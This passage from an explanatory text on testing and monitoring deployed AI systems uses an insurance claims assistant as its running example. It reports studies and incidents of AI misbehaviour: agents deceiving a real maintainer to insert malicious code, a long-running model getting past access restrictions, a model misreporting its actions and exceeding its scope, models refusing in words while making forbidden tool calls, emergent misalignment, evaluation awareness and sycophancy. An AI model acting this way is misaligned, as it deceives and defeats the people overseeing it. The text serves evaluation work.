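Handlers also have to judge the referred claims well, and these are often the hardest. The selective risk of 0.56% doesn't cover the 1,000 claims referred to them. If handlers rush and get 5% of those wrong, they add 50 errors to the assistant's 50, so the whole system makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims, only 25 fewer than the assistant would have made alone. Handlers who see the assistant's proposed decision may also simply agree with it, so the insurer could hide the proposal until they have recorded their own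 decision.

The effects of the delay also matter. An undecided claim can safely wait a day, unless the customer needs the money for somewhere to sleep. A car stopped at a junction can't wait even ten minutes without blocking the street. The insurer can test its fallback by sending handlers 190 old claims in one day and measuring how long they take and how many they get wrong.

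## Testing whether safe behaviour carries over to new situations

A confidence score can flag claims that are too hard for the insurance assistant, but it is less likely to flag a claim that the assistant can easily handle but gets wrong because it does the wrong thing. In storm season, one assistant might misread blurred photographs. Another might read them correctly but approve whatever payment closes the claim fastest, because in its training the fastest decision was usually also the right one. Sharper photographs would fix only the first problem. A count of wrong decisions doesn't distinguish between these failures, so testers have to measure a system's conduct separately from its skill.

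### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations, using agents that learn to play simple video games by trial and reward.

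In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It is rewarded only for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still navigated the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. As with the stars and moons, two rules fitted the training data equally well, and the agent learned the unintended one.

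The researchers also made the end wall permeable. The agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to find the wall.

The agent went for the coin much more often when the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere. But a developer has to know which feature to vary, and for most training data nobody has a list of the features that happen to occur together.

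Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. It compares the probability that something pursuing a goal would make the agent's recorded moves, averaged over possible goals, with the probability that a routine with no goal would make them. If the first probability is larger but the reward is low, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that went to where the goal used to be, and 7% to one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impossible for larger systems, so testers there have to rely on separate scores for skill and conduct.

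### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues described this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and again in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also told users that AI should enslave humans and gave violent or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions.

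After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code that users had not asked for, 20% of its answers to eight questions unrelated to coding were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Another language model judged the answers and removed incoherent ones. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

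They regard this as different from goal misgeneralisation, because the bad behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve any one goal. For a tester, the more worrying results concern how easily a test could miss it:

- The models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test made up of such requests could give them a good score.
- Misconduct was more frequent when the question resembled the training data in format. Some models showed it only when they had to answer in the form of computer code.
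- Researchers could train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. A test without that word would find nothing.

The 20% figure also depends on the eight questions chosen. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions, so averaging over another eight could give a very different figure.

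### From chat to action

Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests in conversation and test whether they do. An agent can also do harm by acting, and a model that behaves safely in chat may not do so as an agent. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that chat-style safety training had improved a model's behaviour more in chat than in agentic tasks.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured a related gap in five open models. It used 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each written in three versions: one for plain chat, one for a model with tools such as a payment system or a patient database, and one with tools and extra pressure to comply. Fixed rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it lacked a required approval. The main measure is how often a request that the model refused in chat led to an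 unsafe call when the model had tools. A model can't change this score simply by refusing more or less often in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call when the standing instructions stressed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
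| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to take an unsafe action. One could not have predicted this difference from the chat results.

Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks. It used a tool on only 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. An agent can avoid harm by doing very little, so a test of conduct needs legitimate tasks as well as forbidden ones. *AgentBoundary* (2026) includes both, in 2,787 groups of matched tasks, and found no system that consistently did authorised work well and also reliably blocked hidden harm.

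Some of the gap that Gupta and colleagues found may come from wording, because the versions with tools mentioned specific tools by name and the chat versions did not. Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts and policies identical and still found that access to tools led models that had complied in text to commit violations. A model that refuses the same chat request only some of the time would also show a gap. A tester can check for this inconsistency by running the chat version several times.

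Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). Restoring this activity to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The activity could therefore serve as a warning signal, but it only partly explains the unsafe calls.

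A model can refuse a request in its reply and still carry it out in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading commercial and open models with simulated tools. All six sometimes told the user they could not help while making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. Anyone who read only the final reply would have marked those runs as safe, so testers need to score the log of actions too.

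Changing the instructions shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the steadiest model and 57 for the most variable. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted such calls just as often, so a deployer who adds a block depends on it to work every time.

### How much artificial tests can show

Researchers deliberately produced most of these failures. CoinRun's designers put the coin in the same place in every training level, and varying its position in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. Every example in Betley and colleagues' coding data was insecure, and they cite later work in which at least 75% had to be insecure for emergent misalignment to appear. Most studies of emergent misalignment use training data written partly by another model. One that used incorrect answers written by people also found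 broad misconduct, but the misconduct was strongly correlated with incoherent answers. Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Cartagena and Teixeira used mock tools that returned sensitive data whatever the model asked for, so their results count attempts rather than actual harm.

These objections are good reasons not to treat 20% or 52% as a forecast for a deployed system. But a few clear counterexamples are still enough to refute the assumption that good conduct in one setting implies good conduct in another. We don't yet know how often ordinary training leaves such gaps. Laboratory studies can't show this, and until recently there was little evidence from real use.

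An artificial test can also make a model look better than it is. Test cases often have invented company names, tidy files and an obvious temptation, and a model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the move from testing to real use is itself a distribution shift, and the test results may not show how the model behaves in use.

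Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that signs of a model noticing it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of runs when it doesn't notice the test and never when it does. The same rise would lower the measured rate of rule-breaking by about a fifth, from 9.8% to 7.9%, even if the model's conduct in use had not changed.

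The rise shows that a model's awareness of being tested can change during training, so a developer who compares behaviour early and late in training should measure awareness at both points. The rise doesn't show that the model behaved better because it noticed the test, or that training taught it to fool testers. It comes from one experimental run and may not apply to other models. A count based on what a model writes will miss runs in which it recognised the test without mentioning it.

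Awareness of being tested could also make a model behave worse, since a model that thinks its surroundings are a game may do things it would not do if it thought they were real. This makes it harder to interpret the most serious incident of 2026 in which testers found misconduct they had not been looking for.

### 122 runs with live internet access

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a computer security challenge, which it ran 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called the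 attempt the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. A Wilson interval for Mythos 5's rate would be 11% to 35%, but it assumes independent runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused material that an earlier one had left, so the true uncertainty is larger. The five other models took none of these actions, but they averaged only about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

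AISI's set-up made the behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. Agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake, so the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. The incident therefore shows that these models could behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

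An old test design may also stop being safe when it is used on newer models. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now plans to limit what agents can reach, watch tests as they run, and check that each task has a legitimate solution.

### Failures that take hours to appear

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during real work. The company had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the user told it to post results only to an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions for participants to post theirs publicly. After about an hour, the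 model got past the restrictions on external access and posted its results publicly.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. A half-hour test can't detect something that takes an hour. Small risks at each action also add up over a long run, as small error rates do in the Tower of Hanoi, and the risk per action may rise as the run goes on. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so a calculation based on short tests could underestimate the risk.

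A series of acceptable steps can also add up to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions, and added a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

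This is the company's own description, and it gives no failure rates. The replays couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly, and tests built from known failures provide little evidence about new ones. But nobody had set up these failures to prove a point, which partly answers the objection about artificial tests.

Two months later, OpenAI's internal tests did find a problem before release, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. One improvement was that it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to the company's head of safety systems, quoted in NDTV Profit's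 *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

If the tests had only scored finished tasks, that persistence might have looked like pure progress. They evidently also measured scope and honesty, and OpenAI acted on the results. The press reports don't include how often or under what conditions the model failed, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to OpenAI's standard.

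### Designing a test of conduct

The insurer's assistant can read policies and order payments of up to $5,000. To test its conduct, the insurer should vary the length of the work, the assistant's tools and permissions, and how realistic the case looks. The insurer should score at least three things in every run: whether the decision was right, whether the assistant stayed within its permissions, and whether its account of its actions matches the log.

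Some cases should tempt it to overstep, such as a claim for $6,000 in a test where the payment tool would accept that amount. Others should require it to go ahead and pay, so that an assistant that refuses everything can't pass. These invented results come from 300 runs of each test:

| Test | Wrong decision on the last claim | Went beyond its permissions | Misreported its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
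| One claim, no tools; the assistant says what it would do | 4 | 0 | Not applicable |
| One claim, can read files | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One claim, can read files and pay | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Forty claims in one session, can read files and pay, policy database fails halfway | 5 | 12 | 7 |

The assistant's skill barely changes from the first test to the last, but its conduct changes more, and it exceeded its permissions in 4% of the long sessions (confidence interval 2.3% to 6.9%). Pooling all 1,200 runs would give a rate of 1.1% and hide the higher rate in long sessions. The tests with no failures are also limited evidence, because after 300 clean runs the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

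The long test differs from the one-claim payment test in two ways, so the insurer can't tell whether the length or the broken database caused the trouble. The insurer needs one test with forty claims and a working database, and another with a single claim and a broken database. Pairwise testing is useful for finding bad combinations, but finding the cause requires changing one condition at a time.

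To check whether the long test is realistic, the insurer could run it once with obviously invented claims and once with equally difficult real claims from last winter, with the names changed. If the assistant behaves worse on the real claims, it may be recognising the invented ones as a test. The insurer can also show both sets to the same model in a separate run and ask which claims look like tests. If the model can't tell them apart, it is less likely that recognising the test explains any difference in results, though the model's answer may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour.

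Even if the claims look real, the payment system should be a copy that can't move money, and the test should have no route to real customers. The insurer can't rely on the assistant to respect its limits during the test, because the test is meant to find out whether it does.

The insurer's statement of operating conditions allows 20 tool uses per task but sets no limit on how many claims the assistant may decide in one session. If session length turns out to be the cause, the insurer can start a new session for every claim and add that rule to the statement.

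## Retesting after the model or the system changes

A finding needs retesting when a change to the system could affect something the finding depends on. If the insurer starts a new session for every claim, for example, the assistant's error rate and its tendency to exceed its permissions might change, so the insurer has to measure both again. The number of claims that handlers can review in a day doesn't depend on how the assistant organises its work, so that finding still holds.

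### Which findings expire

| Change | Findings most in doubt | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Everything measured on the old model | All of them, including conduct on unrelated subjects |
| Compression | Rare slices, long tasks, confidence thresholds | Old and new versions on the same cases; recalculate thresholds |
| New system prompt | Accuracy, refusals and conduct | The full set, on every model that uses the prompt |
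| New tools or memory | Conduct, data releases, work that spans several sessions | Permission tests, broken tools, interrupted and resumed sessions |
| Longer permitted task | Failure rate per task, conduct late in a run | Runs of the full permitted length |
| New user group | The mix of cases and the harm an error does | A fresh sample from the new group |
| Unannounced version change | Everything, until the deployer knows what changed | A small fixed set every day, then the full set |

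Further training can change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to that training. After training on insecure code, for example, GPT-4o also misbehaved outside coding, which repeating only the coding tests would have missed. Retraining by the same procedure also produces a new model. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that the accuracy a provider declares for a retrained system should describe the training procedure, because the accuracy of one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) doesn't describe the next.

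Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. A compressed model can have the same accuracy as the original but make different mistakes. For example, it might get 15 claims wrong that the original got right, and 15 right that the original got wrong. Testers should therefore count the changed answers as well as the net change in accuracy. Confidence scores can also shift, so a threshold set on the original model may refer too few claims for review.

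A short instruction can also make a system perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had found no decline. While investigating users' complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

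Changes to memory and tools can have larger effects, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. They can also make a system worse. In March, Anthropic made a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by staff, partly because it affected only sessions resumed after being idle. New tools can also undo safe behaviour, so refusals in chat need testing again once the model can use them.

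The old tests may not include cases relevant to longer tasks or new users. Short tests missed the misconduct of OpenAI's long-running model, and average results for existing users are weak evidence of how the system will perform for a new group.

Deployers may not know that a supplier has changed the model. The insurer can ask for a fixed, dated version if its supplier offers one, and run the same 200 claims every day. If two decisions normally differ from one day to the next because outputs vary, but one day twelve differ, something has almost certainly changed. The insurer can see this without knowing the right answers. Waiting for complaints is much slower. When Anthropic made three changes that affected different users at different times, it couldn't at first distinguish the resulting complaints from normal variation in feedback.

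### The same average with worse flood decisions

Suppose the supplier releases a new model and the insurer runs its 2,000 test claims again:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 1,900 ordinary claims | 19 (1.0%) | 14 (0.7%) |
| Errors on 100 flood claims | 6 (6%) | 11 (11%) |
| Errors on all claims | 25 (1.25%) | 25 (1.25%) |
| Predicted error rate when 40% of claims are for floods | 3.0% | 4.8% |
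| Flood share at which errors reach 2% | 20% | 12% |

The limit has moved from 20% floods to 12%, barely above the insurer's 10% cap, but the total alone doesn't show this change.

Five extra errors in 100 claims could be luck, so the insurer runs both versions on the 300 flood claims that its handlers have already reviewed. The old version gets 18 wrong and the new one 33. Because the claims are the same, the insurer can look at just the 25 that only one version got right. The old version was right on 20 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. Treating the results as two separate samples would give about 3%, which is weaker evidence of a difference.

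### Releasing a new version

A regression set is a fixed set of cases that a tester runs on every version. The insurer's set should include its random test claims, the flood claims and the failures it found by searching, such as the refused drain claims. The insurer should score the failures found by searching separately, since they aren't a random sample.

Adjusting the prompt until the old failures disappear tunes it to the regression set, so the insurer should test the final version on a new random sample of recent claims. The insurer can add those claims to the regression set afterwards, but will then need a different sample for the next such test.

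The next step is to run the new version in the background, which engineers call shadow running. Both versions decide every incoming claim, but only the old version's decisions take effect. At 500 claims a day, a two-week run covers 7,000 claims, about 350 of them for floods. If the versions disagree on 2% of claims, handlers have 140 extra claims to review, or ten a day. Those reviews are enough to show which version makes fewer errors, because on the other claims both are right or both are wrong. To estimate either version's error rate, handlers must also review a random sample of the claims on which the versions agree.

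Shadow running can't show how customers respond to the new version's decisions. It also works less well for agents, because once the new agent would have sent a different email from the old one, any reply that arrives is to the old agent's email.

The insurer can then release the new version to a random 5% of customers, who send about 25 claims a day. In two weeks the new version would decide only 17 or 18 flood claims, too few to reveal the flood problem, so a small release can't replace the earlier steps.

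Before the release, the insurer should write down what would make it go back to the old version. For example, it could have handlers check all 350 claims from the two weeks and go back after ten errors, or after a single release of another customer's data. If the error rate is still 1.25%, ten or more errors would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If the rate has risen to 4%, the rule would detect the increase about 90% of the time, but if it has only doubled, the rule would detect it less than 40% of the time. The insurer also has to keep the old version available. Going back to it won't recover money already paid.

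### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

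The offline tests used fixed datasets on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. But this test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the new reward had trained the model to win.

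Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy before and was doing related research, but none of its release tests measured it. It launched the update despite a few testers' unease because the numbers were good and the signals from users were positive. It has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

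By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations. In its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a measurement of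 how much more sycophantic the model had become, so outsiders can't tell how large a change the tests missed.

The insurer could make a similar mistake if it judged a new version by customer satisfaction, because few customers complain about being paid too much.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have a formal way to decide which updates need a new review. Makers of medical devices that use machine learning generally lock the model once they have authorisation, according to *AEGIS*. With a predetermined change control plan, a maker can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain:

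- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

If a change fails its test and the maker can't resolve the problem, it should record the failure and not release the change. FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it, because small losses can add up. Four updates that each lose three points might all look acceptable when compared only with the previous version, but together they lose twelve points.

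One of the FDA's invented examples is software that helps doctors assess skin lesions. Its maker may make the software available on new smartphones if their cameras meet the specifications in the plan and the software works equally well on them. Adding a heat-sensing camera requires a new application to the FDA because the plan didn't include it. A version for patients to use themselves also requires one, even though it would analyse the same kind of lesions, because it introduces risks that the plan didn't consider.

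Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, and its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), the maker's own study, compares both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse. The new version detected 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, with a confidence interval for the difference from −1.2 to +9.1 points. It correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%.

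These rates imply that the versions disagreed on ten patients and that the new one was right about eight of them. The update passed, but both versions still detected only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lungs. The maker had used these 300 patients to validate the first version, so the study is better evidence of how the versions differ than of how either would perform on new patients.

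Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. This may be partly because the guidance was not final until December 2024.

### Plans for general-purpose models

A change plan works best when the maker can predict the changes and the device has a fixed purpose. A general-purpose language model usually meets neither condition. In another of FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that detects when a patient becomes unstable and finds that it can now also predict instability. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no tests for it. A new language model may gain many abilities that nobody planned, and its users can try them all immediately.

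The deployer also may not know how the supplier has trained or updated the model. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* notes that a change plan depends on a documented training and update process, which suppliers of closed models often do not disclose.

One answer is to let the supplier change the model freely, provided every new version passes the same tests. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* suggests a similar approach, in which models and prompts can change under a plan and the old version is restored if outputs become too unstable. But such a plan protects only the behaviour it tests. The GPT-4o update would have passed under a plan built from OpenAI's tests at the time. FDA's question about how changes act in combination might have prompted someone to look for sycophancy, but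 it wouldn't have supplied a test for it.

The law leaves many questions about retesting unanswered. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes its provider specified in the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not set out how detailed the specification must be. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a study of agents in lending, reports that US federal guidance issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, and that no US supervisory template covers changes to agents.

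Change plans therefore suit a deployer's system better than the general model inside it. The insurer knows what its assistant is for, so its plan can let staff reword the prompt or adopt a newer model. The new version must meet the 2% tolerance, and its flood error rate must be at most two points above those of both the original and the current version. A new tool, a higher payment limit or a new kind of policy would need fresh approval. Even this modest plan takes a lot of testing. If exactly one of two versions is right on about 8% of flood claims, as in the example, a test on 300 claims measures the difference in their error rates only to within about 3.3 points. The insurer would need at least 800 claims to show that an equally good version is within the two-point limit.

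## Monitoring the limits after release

A system can pass every retest and still exceed its tolerance months later, because customers, weather and rules change even when the model does not. The error rate is hard to monitor directly because the insurer often learns the correct answer late or never. A customer may take months to appeal against a refused claim, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment that was too generous. The insurer therefore has to watch indirect signals and pay handlers to check a sample of decisions.

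| Signal | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of flood claims | Customers are sending different claims | New rules for the same claims |
| Outputs, such as the share of claims paid | The assistant or its claims have changed | Wrong payments and wrong refusals that cancel out |
| Confidence | More claims are hard for the assistant | Confident errors, such as the refused drain claims |
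| Referrals | More claims fall outside the operating conditions | Wrong decisions that the assistant doesn't refer |
| Appeals and corrections | Particular decisions were wrong | Errors that customers don't notice, or that benefit them |
| A random sample checked by handlers | The error rate has changed | Very rare errors |

Only the random sample measures the error rate. The other signals are faster and cheaper, and help handlers decide where to look.

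### Testing for drift

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. The insurer could use one to compare the length of recent claims with the length of those in its original test:

1. It takes the 2,000 test claims and the latest 500 claims.
2. For every possible length *x*, it calculates the share of claims in each set that are no longer than *x*, written *F*(*x*).
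3. It finds the largest gap between the two shares, *D* = max |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 40% of old claims and 55% of new ones have 200 words or fewer, *D* is at least 15 percentage points.
4. It mixes all 2,500 claims together, splits them at random into sets of 2,000 and 500, and calculates *D* again. It repeats this 1,000 times.
5. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the change is significant at the 5% level.

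Here a gap of about 6.8 points would be significant. With 50,000 claims in each set, a gap of 0.9 points would be significant too, so a system that handles many claims will flag changes too small to matter. Whole texts and images have no single number to compare, but the insurer can reuse the classifier that separates old claims from new ones for reweighting, and check whether it does better than chance on claims it was not trained on.

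A significant change in inputs does not always mean more errors. The new phone form makes claims shorter, but the assistant may read short claims just as well. A fall in flood claims from 5% to 1% could also trigger a drift test, even though it would lower the error rate from 1.25% to 1.05%.

### Noticing a storm and confirming the damage

The insurer can detect a storm from a batch of 20 claims, which takes about an hour to arrive at 500 claims a day. Floods are normally 5% of claims, so the insurer expects one in each batch and could raise an alarm at four or more. A batch would trigger the alarm 1.6% of the time at the normal rate, and 98.4% of the time if floods rose to 40% of claims.

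Confirming that the error rate has risen from 1.25% to 3.0% requires checking about 350 claims, or slightly more by an exact calculation, for a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The sample must be this large because errors are rare at both rates. On average, 350 claims contain four or five errors at the old rate and ten or eleven at the new one. If handlers check 25 claims a day, they need two weeks to check them all. During that time, an assistant that decided all 792 claims a day in storm season would make about 190 more errors than at its old rate.

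The insurer should therefore act when the share of flood claims rises, without waiting for errors to appear. It can do so only because handlers have already reviewed 300 flood claims and found a high error rate. A rise in a type of claim whose error rate nobody had measured would only be a reason to start checking those claims.

Tests on the inputs can't detect a change in policy terms. For example, if the insurer stopped covering burst pipes, which make up a tenth of its claims, and nobody updated the assistant, its decisions and confidence would look the same as before, but its error rate would be about 11%. Handlers who checked 25 random claims a day would find at least two errors on 78% of days, compared with 4% before the change. They would catch the new errors only if they applied the new policy themselves.

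### Which decisions to check

The random sample has to include decisions the assistant made confidently, since handlers already see the doubtful ones through referrals. A sample of 25 claims will usually include only one or two floods, so the insurer needs to check extra flood claims to track the flood error rate. If handlers check 100 claims of each kind, the raw error rate will be about 3.5%, so the insurer has to weight the results by each kind's share of all claims to recover the overall rate of 1.25%.

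The figure of 350 claims is for a single test. An insurer that runs a new test every two weeks should expect slightly more than one false alarm a year. It could instead keep a running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart. Each wrong decision adds ln(3.0/1.25), or about 0.88, and each right one subtracts ln(98.75/97.0), or about 0.018, but the total never drops below zero. About 49 right decisions cancel one error, so the total reaches an alarm level when errors come close together. The insurer can choose that level by simulating how often different levels would cause false alarms at the usual error rate.

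### What practitioners find hard

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems that people in the field have with monitoring. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The report sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

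Monitoring a system's limits is mostly functionality monitoring. Workshop participants asked how to establish a baseline for it and how far performance should deviate before somebody acts. They lacked good ground truth, and according to one of the papers, correct answers after release are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They also had trouble detecting drift, comparing alternative models and keeping records long enough to see slow declines. One participant said it was unclear what to do when a monitor detected an anomaly. Others worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get.

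Rao and colleagues aimed to document these difficulties and did not test ways to solve them. NIST lists how often to monitor as one of its open questions. The insurer avoids the baseline problem because it measured the error rate and set a tolerance before release, but it still has to pay for the ground truth.

### Do 91% of models degrade?

Articles on monitoring often claim that 91% of machine learning models get worse over time. One example is *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* by Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software. The number comes from an experiment in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022).

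Researchers tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets and observed degradation over time in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. The models made numerical predictions of the next day's weather in Basel, delays at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the next day's closing price of 11 shares. Each model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for a later period without retraining. The researchers repeated this for thousands of randomly chosen dates and divided the later error by the error at the time of training. They used the mean squared error, so a ratio of 2 means that the typical error grew by about 41%.

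The 91% is therefore a share of 128 combinations in one experiment. It doesn't describe models in general, and it doesn't show how much worse the tested models became or whether any decline exceeded a tolerance that mattered. The combinations are also far from independent, since 11 of the datasets cover share prices and 15 cover airports. Some of the decline may come from the choice of model. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a share price higher than any in that data. None of the models was a language model or made decisions like those of the claims assistant.

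The experiment is more useful as evidence about drift. Vela and colleagues excluded data with abrupt changes, yet some models worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year, while a simple linear model remained accurate. Other models stayed accurate even though the data clearly shifted. The researchers conclude that drift alone can't explain failures or determine when to retrain, so it makes sense to check answers as well as inputs. For some models, the typical error barely changed but the errors varied much more, so an insurer that tracked only the typical error would miss the decline.

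### Bugs that the evaluations missed

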